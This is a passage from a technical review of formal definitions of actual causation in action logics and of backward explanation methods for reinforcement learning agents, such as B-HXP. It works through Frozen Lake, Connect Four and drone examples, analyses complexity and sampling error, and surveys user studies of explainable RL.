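The effect is "some car is hacked", and the chain consists of the drive and the attack at the intersection. The first remote attack is not in the chain because its effect did not last, and the second is not because the car was already hacked. The drive passes the but-for test because without it, the attack at the intersection is impossible, the patch stays in place, and the second remote attack fails too.

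If nobody had installed or erased a patch, the chain would be the same, but the attack at the intersection would no longer pass the test, because the second remote attack would have succeeded without it. Khan and Soutchanski conclude that an action can be a cause without passing this test. They replace it with the weaker condition that the effect must have been false just before the last action in the chain and true ever after. They prove that their new definition identifies exactly the same chains as the one from 2018. The weaker condition was already part of the 2018 definition, which helps explain the match. Their program, which uses the simpler 2018 definition, found causes in under 0.02 seconds in a world of about 20 blocks.

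They also state a theorem in the other direction, that every action passing the but-for test is in the chain. An example in the 2019 slides by Batusov and Soutchanski contradicts it. Someone switches three signals on, one after another, and then switches the first one off. The effect, "at least two signals are on", becomes true with the second action and stays true, so the chain contains the first two actions but not the third. The third still passes the but-for test, because without it only the second signal would be on at the end.

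Batusov and Soutchanski call the third switch a maintenance cause because it protected the effect from a later threat. They find it by regressing the effect through the threat, which here is switching off the first signal. The result is the condition "at least two signals other than the first are on", which the third switch made true. A full explanation needs both kinds of cause, because the achievement causal chain explains only how the effect came about. If an agent walked to a safe place and then blocked the door behind it, that chain would include the walk but omit blocking the door.

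Khan and Soutchanski also claim that no shorter part of a chain would produce the effect by itself. An example in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) contradicts this claim. In the example, the repair of a cooling system counts as a cause of its next failure, although the first failure alone would have been enough to produce the effect.

### An agent that knows everything that happened except the cause

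The procedure assumes full knowledge of the initial situation. Khan and Soutchanski (2019), in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, show what can happen when an agent lacks it. In their example, a driverless car has a system that prevents collisions during turns. If someone has corrupted the system, turning damages the car. The car drives from I to J and turns there. Then a hacker corrupts the system, and the car drives on to K, turns again and is damaged.

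If the system was intact at the start, the turn at K caused the damage. For the turn to cause damage, the system had to be corrupted and the car had to be at K. Tracing these conditions back gives the following chain: drive to J, hack, drive to K, turn at K. The turn at J is not part of the chain because the system still worked then.

The car, however, doesn't know whether its system was intact at the start. If the system was already corrupted, the turn at J caused the damage, the chain is drive to J, then turn at J, and the hack was not a cause. The car knows the full list of actions and that it is damaged, but it cannot tell which chain is right. Under Khan and Soutchanski's definition, an agent knows the causes when the chain is the same in every initial situation it considers possible.

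The car can still be sure that the drive to J is a cause, because it appears in both chains. Khan and Yves Lespérance later proved the general result that an agent can know some causes of an effect and be unsure of others. All of this assumes that the agent notices every action, including the hack, but real victims often don't notice that they have been hacked.

### When the environment chooses the response

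Uncertainty can also enter at every step. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, split each action into the agent's choice and the environment's response, which the agent cannot control. If the record includes the responses, the ordinary definition applies. The new problem arises when the record contains only the agent's choices and the final effect.

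In their example, a robot sends a message from location 0 and then moves to locations 1, 2 and 3. Locations 1 and 2 are risky, and the robot may become vulnerable to interference when it enters either one. At the end it is vulnerable. The environment has two possible responses at each risky location, so there are four possible runs. The run in which the robot never becomes vulnerable contradicts the observation, which leaves three.

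An action certainly caused the effect if it is a cause in all the remaining runs, and possibly caused it if it is a cause in at least one. The move to location 1 certainly caused the vulnerability. It did so directly in two of the runs, and in the third the robot became vulnerable at location 2, which it could reach only from location 1. The move to location 2 is only a possible cause, because in two of the runs the robot was already vulnerable when it got there. The message and the last move are not causes in any run.

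These verdicts don't include probabilities, so the move to location 2 would be a possible cause whether the chance of harm there was one in a million or nearly one. "Certainly" is also weaker than it may sound, because the move to location 1 may only have brought the robot to the place from which it went on to location 2.

An earlier version of this work, from 2024, checked every possible run. The number of runs grows exponentially. Twenty actions with two possible responses each already give more than a million. The 2025 paper avoids this by extending regression from ordinary facts to statements about causes. It removes the last action from the history and rewrites the question in terms of the shorter history. An action b is a cause of the effect after the last action a in exactly three cases:

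- b is the last action itself, and it made the effect true.
- The effect held both before and after a, and b had caused it earlier.
- The last action made the effect true, and b caused the conditions that allowed it to do so.

Repeating this step eventually leaves a question about the initial situation alone. The environment's response stays in the formula as an unknown, as in "for every response e", so one formula covers all the runs.

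It is unclear how much this saves in practice. Khan and colleagues describe the formulas as more compact than before, but they have not implemented the method. A formula can still grow with each step, and their worked example, which has only two moves, takes a long appendix to reduce to "true".

### Is this a counterfactual definition?

Liu and Belle object that the 2018 definition, unlike the but-for test, is not based on counterfactuals. They also find its recursion hard to follow. They define the cause as the shortest opening part of the history that meets two conditions. The effect must hold from the end of that part onwards, and it must not hold if one removes that part and any later actions that become impossible as a result.

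The difference shows when a robot picks up object C and then object D, and the effect is "the robot is holding C or D". The achievement causal chain contains only picking up C. Under Liu and Belle's definition, the cause is both actions, because without the first the robot would still have ended up holding D. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition treats the fire that needed only one trigger the same way. Liu and Belle prove that their cause always contains the whole achievement causal chain. Their cause is also quick to find, since the number of checks for a history of n actions grows only in proportion to n log n.

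But the cause can include too much. In one of Liu and Belle's examples, a robot picks up a fragile object C and drops it. It then picks up D, cools it until it becomes fragile, and drops it too. The effect is "C or D is broken". The first two actions broke C, but removing them doesn't prevent the effect, because D would still break. Removing the first three does, since the robot can't cool or drop an object it never picked up. The cause therefore consists of picking up C, dropping it and picking up D, which Liu and Belle acknowledge looks counterintuitive.

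A definition that always starts from the first action cannot skip irrelevant actions near the beginning, even in a simple case. Suppose the robot picks up D, then picks up C and drops it, and the effect is "C is broken". The shortest opening part of the history that ends with C broken is the whole history, so picking up D becomes part of the cause although it had nothing to do with C. The achievement causal chain skips such actions.

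The 2026 paper by Khan and colleagues keeps the older definition and offers a counterfactual test to support it. It also extends the definition to quantities that change continuously, so an effect can appear some time after its cause. In one example, the core of a nuclear plant starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures at second 5, and the core heats up by 35 degrees per second. The cooling system fails at second 15, and the rate rises to 100 degrees per second. Someone measures the radiation at second 20, and a worker fixes the pipe at second 26. The effect is a core temperature of at least 1,000 degrees.

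The core is at 300 degrees when the cooling system fails, and its temperature passes 1,000 degrees at second 22. The last action before that is the radiation measurement, which doesn't affect the temperature. Under the definition, the cause is instead the failure of the cooling system, because that action started the kind of heating under way when the core reached 1,000 degrees.

To test this, Khan and colleagues replace the cause with an action that does nothing. They then apply the definition to the altered history and replace any new cause, repeating this until they find none. This removes the backups that would otherwise have produced the effect. In the nuclear plant, one replacement is enough, because with only the ruptured pipe the core reaches just 685 degrees by second 26. In the hacked car without a patch, the same procedure would remove the attack at the intersection and then the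 second remote attack, after which the car is no longer hacked.

They prove that by the end of this procedure either the effect has disappeared or the altered history has become impossible, provided that none of the conditions that drive the change held at the start. The proof only weakly supports the definition, because the procedure keeps removing actions until none count as causes under that definition. Khan and colleagues point out that a definition under which the last action in the history is always the cause would pass the same test.

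## How is the chain built when the environment is random?

Regression needs rules that determine the result of every action, but on slippery ice the same action can have different results. Saulières and colleagues designed B-HXP for environments like this. The method replaces the exact condition with a description of states from which the agent would have been at least as likely to reach the outcome as it was from the recorded state.

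One round goes as follows:

1. Take the last l actions of the trajectory as the window.
2. Compute the importance score of each action in the window for the current predicate, looking l steps ahead.
3. Keep the action with the highest score, and take the state s in which the agent chose it.
4. Derive a new predicate from s.
5. Move the window back so that it covers the l actions before s, and repeat with the new predicate.

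The predicate has to change because the horizon is short. A short horizon keeps the scores exact, whereas one as long as the trajectory would often require an approximation. But with l = 4, an agent more than four cells from the goal can't reach it within the horizon, so all its actions would score 0 under the predicate "the agent is at the goal". The intermediate predicate replaces the distant goal with something the agent could have achieved within four steps.

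Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are simple once the scores are available. Most of the difficulty is in step 4.

### Which states are good enough?

The new predicate should describe what was useful about s. An earlier version of the paper, *Backward explanation via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024), explains that B-HXP measures usefulness by the utility of the state, which is the utility of the action the policy picks there.

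Any other state x counts as good enough if its utility is at least that of s:

u(x) ≥ u(s)

This standard depends on the agent's chance of the outcome from s. If that chance was 90%, only states with at least a 90% chance pass, but if it was 10%, a state with a 10% chance passes. If it was 0, every state passes, because no utility is below 0.

The full description of s could serve as the new predicate, since s is as good as itself, but it would be too restrictive. B-HXP therefore removes as many features from the description as it can.

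### Dropping features one at a time

The procedure comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, such as loan applications into approved and declined. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) look for a small set of a case's features that is enough to keep it in its class. They start with all the features and go through them in a fixed order. They drop a feature if at least a share δ of the cases that match on the other remaining features are in the same class. Otherwise they keep it.

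One of their examples has three features and 32 possible cases. Fixing the first and third features leaves four cases, all in the same class as the original. Fixing only the third leaves 16, of which 15 (0.9375) are in that class. The third feature is therefore enough by itself when δ = 0.93, but not when δ = 1, because of the single exception.

B-HXP uses the same procedure with "good enough" as the class. For Bob's state just before the meal, freeing happiness gives two matching states, freeing tiredness as well gives four, and freeing fuel too gives eight. He ends up not hungry from all eight, so the share is 1, and B-HXP drops all three features and keeps hunger and the full fridge.

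The fridge clearly has to stay in the predicate, but it is less obvious why hunger does, since Bob might be expected to end up not hungry after four steps if he starts that way. Hunger stays only if some states with a full fridge and no hunger turn out worse, for instance because Bob skips the meal and is hungry again by the end. With δ = 1, one such state is enough. In slides from 2023, Saulières and colleagues work through the same example with δ = 0.8. Hunger could then be dropped only if at least 13 of the 16 states that match without it were good enough. So at least four of the eight states without hunger must fail. The result depends on what happens in those states, which the example doesn't specify.

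The remaining features are called a locally minimal probabilistic abductive explanation. The explanation is abductive because the features are sufficient for the classification, and probabilistic because δ may be less than 1. "Locally minimal" means that removing any single remaining feature would bring the share below δ.

A smaller set may still exist. Suppose a machine has two dials with ten settings each, and it works if both dials are at 1 or if neither is. Both are at 1, and δ, the required share of settings in which the machine works, is 0.7. If only one dial is free, the machine works in one of ten settings, so neither dial can be dropped on its own. If both are free, it works in 82 of 100 settings, which is enough. A search that drops features one at a time stops before it tries this, so it keeps both dials fixed at 1. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) also points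 out that the condition can fail for a set of features and hold for a smaller one. Such cases were rare in the experiments of Izza and colleagues.

### The order of dropping can change the story

Suppose Bob's state also included money, and before the meal he had both a full fridge and enough money for a restaurant. Either would have let him eat. If the search tries removing the full fridge first, it can drop that condition because the money is enough. It then has to keep the money, and the next round looks for the action that earned it, presumably work. If the search tries removing the money first, it keeps the full fridge, and the next round finds the shopping. The order of the search therefore changes which action the explanation names, even though the trajectory and the policy are the same.

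The paper's full definition does not require this choice. It joins every smallest sufficient set of features with "or", which here gives "Bob is hungry and has a full fridge, or Bob is hungry and has money". The number of such sets can be enormous, so the program computes only one locally minimal set. Saulières and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters. For future work, they suggest choosing it by estimating how much each feature contributes, and checking whether a different order leads to different important actions.

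In the published examples, the program also checks no more than ten matching states for each feature it tests, so with δ = 0.7 it drops a feature if at least seven of the ten are good enough. A sample this small often gives the wrong answer. If only half of all the matching states are good enough, the program will still drop the feature about 17% of the time. If 80% are good enough, it will wrongly keep the feature about 12% of the time. A Connect Four board has 42 cells to test, so a predicate for that game probably contains some of these mistakes.

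*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024), which Cooper co-wrote, studies sample-based explanations in general. It finds that sampling greatly reduces the worst-case complexity of computing explanations but removes the guarantee that all the explanations a method can return are coherent with one another.

### δ is a share of states

A value of δ = 0.8 means that at least 80% of the states matching the new predicate are as good as s or better. It does not mean an 80% chance of success, because that chance also depends on how good s is. If the agent had a 30% chance of winning from s, at least four out of five matching states offer at least a 30% chance, and the rest may offer none. Averaged over all the matching states, the chance of winning is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%.

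The paper blurs this point in its Connect Four example, which describes δ = 0.8 as at least an 80% chance of winning from positions that satisfy the predicate. That would follow, as an average over those positions, if the agent had been certain to win from s. The slides describe Bob's example correctly: at least 80% of the states in which he is hungry and has a full fridge have a utility of 1.

The share also counts every state equally, however often the agent visits it. A predicate can pass with δ = 0.8 even if the agent spends most of its time in the 20% of states that fail.

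### A win on the frozen lake

The paper's Frozen Lake example has 12 recorded actions, numbered 0 to 11, and ends at the goal. The window is four actions long and δ is 0.7. Five features describe the state: the agent's position, its previous position, the position of a nearby hole, its distance from the start and the number of holes on the map. The number of holes never changes, so it can't distinguish one state from another. Saulières and colleagues included this feature to check that the search would always drop it, and the search did.

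Positions below are (row, column). The goal at (8,8) is 14 moves from the start at (1,1), so the 12 recorded actions must be the last part of a longer walk.

| Round | Predicate to explain | Steps scored | Scores | Step chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent is at the goal | 8, 9, 10, 11 | −0.001, 0.04, 0.012, 0.114 | 11 |
| 2 | The distance from the start is 13 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.006, −0.008, 0.102, 0.087 | 9 |
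| 3 | The agent is at (5,8), was last at (5,7), and the nearby hole is at (6,7) | 5, 6, 7, 8 | −0.0003, 0.0, −0.001, −0.0003 | 6, then stop |

In round 1, the last action has the highest score. The agent was at (7,8), directly above the goal and on the right-hand edge of the map, and it chose to go right. This was safer than going down, even though the edge blocks the way. The standard map for this problem has a hole at (7,7), immediately to the left, and an agent going down could slide into it. An agent that pushes against the edge can only stay where it is, slide up or slide down, and this one slid down into the goal.

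The score of 0.114 can be worked out by hand, assuming that the policy also goes right at (6,8), where there is a hole on the left too. After one attempt at (7,8), the agent is at the goal with probability 0.2. With two steps available, it can also stay put on the first and slide down on the second, which gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. Three steps give 0.4 and four give about 0.458. The alternatives are

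- *down*: 0.6 for reaching the goal at once, plus 0.2 × 0.4 for sliding into the edge and then having three steps left, which makes 0.68,
- *left*: about 0.218, because the agent usually falls into the hole, and
- *up*: about 0.133.

These three average about 0.343, and 0.458 − 0.343 gives a score of about 0.114 before rounding.

So going right, the action B-HXP ranks as most important for the win, was less likely to win within four steps than going down. Its score is positive only because going left or up does so poorly. The policy is still sensible, because going down fails at least 20% of the time due to the hole, while going right wins at least 83% of the time if the number of steps is unlimited and the policy goes down at (5,8), as it did in this trajectory. A horizon of four steps is too short to show that advantage.

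In round 2, the search describes the state at (7,8) and drops every feature except the distance from the start, which is 13. The only cells at that distance are (7,8) and (8,7), the goal's two neighbours, so "distance 13" means the agent is next to the goal, which is a sensible thing to explain next. From at least 70% of the states that the search sampled at this distance, the agent had at least a 0.458 chance of being at the goal four steps later.

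The order of the features matters here too. If the search had tried to drop the distance before the position, it could have done so without changing anything, because the position determines the distance. It would probably have ended with "the agent is at (7,8)", a narrower predicate that leaves out the other neighbour.

The new window covers steps 7 to 10, so steps 8, 9 and 10 receive a second score. Step 9, in which the agent moved down from (5,8) to (6,8), rises from 0.04 to 0.102 and is now the highest. Step 10 brought the agent to (7,8), next to the goal, but its score of 0.087 is second, and the explanation leaves it out.

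Under this predicate, winning quickly counts against an action in this round, even though winning was the original outcome to explain. The goal is at distance 14, so an agent that gets next to it and then wins before the four steps are over no longer satisfies "distance 13" when the predicate is checked.

In round 3, the state at (5,8) leads to a much narrower predicate. The search drops only the distance and the number of holes, so the predicate still requires the agent to be at (5,8), to have come from (5,7) and to have (6,7) as its nearby hole. The previous position is a strange condition to keep, since it has no effect on how the agent slides. It can matter only through the policy, so the trained agent presumably behaves differently at (5,8) depending on how it got there.

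To satisfy this predicate at the end of a four-step horizon, the agent has to move from (5,7) to (5,8) on exactly the fourth step. That is very unlikely whatever it does first, so all four scores are practically zero. Step 6 has the highest score, 0.0, only because the others are slightly negative. The utility of the state at step 6 is 0, and the search stops there without scoring steps 0 to 4.

Saulières and colleagues attribute the tiny scores to the predicate being too specific, but the fixed horizon also contributes. Step 8 took the agent from (5,7) to (5,8), so the predicate became true one step after that action. If B-HXP checked the predicate then, going right from (5,7) would have a utility of about 0.6 and going left would have 0. But B-HXP checks four steps after each action, even the last one in the window, and by then the agent has usually left (5,8). This is the same distortion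 as in the corridor example, but within a single window. Checking each action at the end of its window would avoid it.

The useful part of the explanation is that going down at (5,8) helped the agent get next to the goal, and going right from there helped it win. Saulières and colleagues consider the selected actions meaningful but say the predicates soon become too specific to help much. The slides show the same trajectory with δ = 0.8 instead of 0.7. The predicates involve the same features and the scores are almost identical, so the exact threshold made little difference here.

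### Does the printed algorithm match its description?

According to the paper's text, the search stops when it has examined every action at least once, or when the utility of the chosen action is 0. The second condition makes sense because if s has a utility of 0, every state is good enough, so the search could drop all the features. The new predicate would then be true everywhere, leaving nothing to explain.

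The pseudocode in the paper does something slightly different. In words, it reads:

1. Set the window to the last l actions, or to the whole trajectory if it is shorter than that.
2. If the window begins at step 0, or the last utility was 0, stop and return the results.
3. Score the actions in the window and choose the highest.
4. Record the utility of its state and derive the new predicate.
5. Add the action and the predicate to the results.
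6. Set the window to the l actions before the chosen one, or to as many as there are, and return to step 2.

The problem is in step 2. The program checks whether the window has reached the beginning of the trajectory *before* it scores that window, so it never scores the earliest window.

As a result, the program misses the shopping in Bob's day, although the paper uses this example to show how the method finds it. Bob's seven actions are numbered 0 to 6, with work as 0, shopping as 1 and eating as 4. The first window covers actions 3 to 6, and the program chooses eating. The next window covers actions 0 to 3. Because this window begins at 0, the loop ends, and the program returns eating as the only important action. For a trajectory with no more than l actions, the printed loop returns nothing.

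This may be only a misprint, but the published results don't show whether it is. In the paper's Connect Four and drone runs, steps 0 and 1 have no scores, which is what the printed loop would produce. But two runs in the 2023 slides include scores for a short final window, of two actions in one run and one in the other. The Frozen Lake win isn't evidence either way, because that search ended for the other reason.

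The fix is to score the window first and then stop if it began at step 0. The pseudocode also needs two smaller corrections. It includes the window's end point among the candidates, so an action chosen in one round could be chosen again in the next. The tables show that the actual windows leave it out. The loop also adds an action to the results before checking whether the utility was 0. Followed literally, it would list step 6 of the Frozen Lake trajectory as an important action, even though the agent had no chance of satisfying the predicate from there.

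Even the corrected rule can end the search early. Once the window that begins at step 0 has been scored, every action has been scored at least once, and the search ends. In Bob's case, the last chosen action is shopping. Work, which comes before it, has been scored for "Bob is hungry and has a full fridge", but not for whatever made the shopping possible. If Bob's state recorded money and he needed his wages to buy food, B-HXP would still stop at the shopping. Regression would continue, because it stops only when the condition it is tracing was true from the beginning.

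### What B-HXP has to know

Like HXP, B-HXP requires a deterministic policy and access to the policy's action in every state. A trained policy can act strangely in states the agent has never visited, and its behaviour there affects which features stay in the predicate.

States must also be described as a list of features, each with a known set of possible values. This is natural for a board game, but for a robot with a camera, someone first has to turn the images into features, and predicates can't include anything that this step leaves out.

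On the frozen lake, the features depend on one another, since the agent can't be at (1,1) and also 13 moves from the start. B-HXP therefore counts only actual states when it computes the share. Izza and colleagues instead assume that the features are independent, so that every combination of values is possible and has the same weight. Under that assumption, "distance 13" would match 64 positions, including 62 that aren't 13 moves from the start.

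Like HXP, B-HXP needs transition probabilities, which Saulières and colleagues call a strong assumption. An approximation learned from experience can replace them, but its errors can change the result. Suppose someone underestimates how slippery the lake is and gives each sideways slide a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.2. With the same policy, the score of going right at (7,8) falls from 0.114 to about −0.026, because going down now looks much safer and waiting for a lucky slide takes longer. The highest score in the first window is then about 0.017, for going down at (5,8). The chain would start with that action and leave out the move that ended at the goal.

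## What does the backward method cost, and how good are its explanations?

B-HXP works in short windows because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. If an action can have b results, k steps can lead to as many as b^k futures. On the frozen lake b is 3, so 12 steps can lead to as many as 3¹² = 531,441 futures, while a four-step window has at most 3⁴ = 81. The calculation also covers the actions the agent didn't take, so with four actions available in each state, scoring a 12-action trajectory at a 12-step horizon means following up to 12 × 4 × 531,441 futures, or about 25.5 million. Three rounds of B-HXP, each scoring four actions with a four-step window, need at most 3,888.

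These counts are upper limits, because many paths across the lake end in the same cell. A program that merges those paths needs to track at most the 64 cells of the map. The growth is a serious problem when the futures stay distinct, for instance because the state records everything the agent has done.

Saulières and colleagues use a state of this kind to prove that the forward calculation is hard. In everyday terms, the agent moves around a group of people, some of whom know each other. At each step it goes to a random person it hasn't visited yet, and the state records everyone visited. The predicate is "all the people visited know each other". If there are five people and the agent visits three, including the one it starts with, the other two can be any of six equally likely pairs. If the predicate has a probability of 1/3, then in exactly two of those pairs, both people know each other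 and the first person.

Any method that computes the utility can therefore be used to count such circles. Counting circles of size k is a standard hard problem, so computing the utility is hard too (technically, #W[1]-hard). This means researchers don't expect any algorithm to confine the explosive growth in running time to k alone. The running time also depends on the size of the environment, and more strongly when the horizon is longer.

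B-HXP avoids the long horizon but has to derive a new predicate in each round. To do this exactly, it must count how many states matching a partial description are good enough. Saulières and colleagues show that this is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The difficulty comes from the number of features, and the problem is tractable when there are few. Bob's five yes-or-no features allow 32 states, and 20 such features would allow more than a million. A Connect Four board has 42 cells, each empty or holding one of two colours, which gives about 10²⁰ combinations, although most could never occur in a game.

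B-HXP thus evaluates sampled states to avoid evaluating distant futures. This is worthwhile for a long trajectory through simple states, but not for a short one through complicated states. Even with the limit of ten sampled states per feature, deriving the predicate can take more computation than scoring the actions. In Connect Four with a window of three, scoring the actions of one round takes up to 3 × 7 × 7³ = 7,203 futures. Deriving the predicate by testing 42 cells with ten states each takes up to 42 × 10 × 7³ = 144,060, or 20 times as many.

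### A shortcut for the forward method

The forward method also has a version that needs less computation, approximate HXP. It follows every possible result for the first steps and assumes that each of the last n steps has its most likely result. In those last steps, the agent on the lake always moves in the direction it chose. In the drone problem, the wind that pushes the drones always blows to the right. In Connect Four, the opponent always plays the move that a trained opponent would choose.

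Saulières and colleagues tested the shortcut on 1,000 five-action trajectories for each predicate. The running times and similarities below are for n = 4, where only the first step is random. The last column is an average over all values of n.

| Problem | Exact, seconds | Shortcut, seconds | Similarity of scores | Same top action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.954 | 87% |
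| Drones, predicates about one drone | 28.19 | 0.81 | 0.961 | 87% |
| Drones, predicates about all four | 27.69 | 0.80 | 0.967 | 89% |
| Connect Four | 21.51 | 0.33 | 0.918 | 76% |

The similarities are high partly because the measure is lenient. It takes the distance between the two lists of scores, divides it by the largest possible distance, and subtracts the result from 1. The largest distance occurs when every score is 1 in one list and −1 in the other, which never comes close to happening. In the lost game of Connect Four from the same paper, the shortcut with n = 4 has a similarity of 0.921 to the exact scores, only slightly higher than the 0.919 that a list giving every move a score of 0 would have.

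The last column is more informative, as it shows that the shortcut and the exact scores disagreed on the most important move in about a quarter of the Connect Four games. With n = 4, this happened in the lost game, where the shortcut scored the second-last move at 0.5 and the last move at 0.393, while the exact scores are 0.234 and 0.256. Such an error would do more damage in a backward search, because a wrong choice in one round changes what all the later rounds try to explain.

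The shortcut doesn't always save time either. With n = 1, the lost game took 7.5 seconds instead of 6.74, because finding the opponent's most likely move requires running a neural network.

Even the "exact" drone scores are simplified. Saulières and colleagues let the wind vary only for the drone under study and gave the other three the most likely wind. If the wind could push each of the four drones in four directions, every step would have up to 256 results instead of four.

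### Connect Four and the drones

Saulières and colleagues tried B-HXP on both of these harder problems with a window of three actions. Explaining a won game of Connect Four took 10 seconds with δ = 0.8. The explanation contained four moves, three of which set up the winning diagonal. Explaining a drone trajectory took 13 seconds with δ = 1.

These times are short for trajectories of about 12 actions. In the forward experiments with drones, each additional random step roughly tripled the calculation time over most of the range. At that rate, the 28 seconds for five actions would grow to about 40 hours for 12. The machines may have differed, but not by enough to explain such a gap.

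The Connect Four result is plausible, since a move that builds the winning line matters. But anyone can see from the final board which four tokens form the diagonal. It is harder to tell which move left the opponent unable to block it, and there is no independent answer to check the four chosen moves against. The scores also depend on how likely the opponent is to make each reply, and Saulières and colleagues acknowledge in their forward work that nobody knows these probabilities for an average player.

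The intermediate predicates are less convincing than the actions. As on the frozen lake, they soon become too specific. This is to be expected, because the agent can rarely satisfy a narrow predicate within a few steps. The next state chosen might have a utility of only 0.01, while most other states have a utility of exactly 0. Freeing almost any feature lets in many states that fail the test, so the feature has to stay in the predicate. The new predicate is therefore narrow too, and the problem gets worse with each round.

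In Connect Four, every turn adds tokens that never leave the board, so a predicate that fixes all 42 cells can be true only when the board holds exactly the right number of tokens. B-HXP checks the predicate three steps after each action, and only the first of the three actions in the window can satisfy it. When B-HXP checks the other two, the board holds too many tokens, so they score 0 however much they contributed.

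Sampling only ten states per feature makes the predicates even less reliable. Even at δ = 1, the strictest setting, where all ten states must pass, the program misses the bad states 35% of the time if one in ten matching states is bad. If the true share of matching states that pass is 80%, checking 100 states instead of ten would cut the typical error in the estimated share from about 13 percentage points to about 4, but would take ten times as much computation.

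The evidence for B-HXP consists of a few short trajectories that its inventors inspected themselves. They had no known causes to check the chains against, and they didn't test whether the chains help anyone understand an agent.

### Do explanations like these help people?

The lack of a user study is common in this field. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers routinely leave people out of their evaluations, or ask them only how confident they feel or how well they think they understand. They call for tests of what people can do with an explanation, such as debugging an agent. Evaluations haven't changed much in recent work. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, graph how the numbers of different units in a strategy game affect one another, and their evidence from people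 comes from an exploratory, qualitative study with experts.

Some studies of related explanations do measure performance. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested COViz with a simulated car on a highway. COViz shows two futures in one video. In one, the car takes its chosen action, and in the other it takes its second-best action and then follows its policy for seven steps. The researchers trained three cars with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right. Participants watched four situations per car and judged which of two rewards the car prioritized.

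The first study had 115 participants after exclusions, and each saw one type of explanation. The second had 49, who each saw every type except the plain clips. "Reward bars" are charts showing the car's estimate of how much of each kind of reward an action will bring.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the car's behaviour only | 0.31 | not tested |
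| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars together | 0.64 | 0.63 |

People who saw what would have happened otherwise did much better when they also saw what the agent expected to gain. Amitai and colleagues describe COViz and reward bars as each better than random on their own. Guessing between two rewards would give 0.5, so this can be true only if participants had another answer to choose from.

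Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last, although participants gave the most correct answers with the combination. In the first study, the group that saw only the clips had the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, and the fewest correct answers, though the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. A survey showing that people like backward chains would therefore be weak evidence that the chains work.

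Amitai and colleagues first selected situations by the differences between Q-values, but they also ran into a problem that affects any method built on single actions. In many of these situations, the car made its one forced deviation and then returned to its original path, so the two videos looked almost the same. They switched to situations where the two futures led to states of very different value after seven steps.

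### Chains that point forward

Researchers have also tested explanations built from chains of actions, although these chains ran forward in time. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) built explanations of the form "A enables B, and B causes C" in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. For example, an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II trains marines because this enables it to attack, and attacking destroys enemy units. The links come from a causal graph that the researchers drew by hand, and a neural network predicts which later action the current one enables.

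The researchers chose this form after asking 30 people to explain an agent's behaviour in their own words. Many of the 240 answers mentioned an action the agent would take later, but the participants had just predicted the agent's next action, which may have turned their attention to the future. Psychologists have also found explanations of past events in which each event creates the conditions for the next. For example, a storm leaves water that freezes, and someone slips on the ice the next day. This gives some support to the backward chain format, which links an agent's actions in the same way.

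In the main experiment, 90 participants saw three scenarios and three types of explanation in varying combinations, then made four predictions per scenario. The shares of correct predictions were:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | With the enabled action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 0.38 | 0.50 or 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Building together with the agent | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

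The paper gives two slightly different figures for causal explanations in the first scenario. These explanations name the agent's reasons and goals but not the action it is preparing for. They come from an earlier method that *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) tested on 120 people. Explanations that also named the action were clearly better only in the building task, and the differences in the other two scenarios could be due to chance.

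The building task was unusual because participants had to choose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's. An explanation that includes what the agent is preparing for almost tells a partner what to do. Someone investigating a past failure doesn't need that help, because the later actions are already on record. The result shows that people can follow a link of the form "this made that possible", but it doesn't show that such links help them find a mistake.

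The hand-drawn graph also matters because the researchers had checked that the links people saw made sense. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) replaces it with a graph learned from data, and its chains also run from an action to its later rewards. B-HXP finds its links automatically too, and some of them would puzzle most readers, such as the frozen lake predicate that included the agent's previous cell.

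### Finding out why an agent failed

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that is closer to the purpose of backward tracing. Its 70 participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game world with odd recipes, some of which used lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants identified the change by picking one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

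Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the run. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing how the world would have had to look for the agent to take the right action. These images came from a model trained to predict the previous state from the next one.

| What had changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was gone | 27% | 3% |
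| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| An essential object was blocked | 62% | 27% |
| An essential object was gone | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The explanation group also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the others, roughly three and a half minutes per scenario. The effect on the objective task was large, which suggests that describing the state an agent needed can help people diagnose a failure. Intermediate predicates also describe states, so they may help too.

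But the task was easier than backward tracing in two ways. Singh and colleagues had already located the step at which the agent left the best path and included it among the four snapshots, so participants never had to search a whole trajectory for it. They also deliberately overtrained the agents on one fixed layout, so the generated images tended to show that layout, and participants could spot the difference by comparing the two pictures. If an agent were trained in varied surroundings, its generated images would have no single layout to reproduce.

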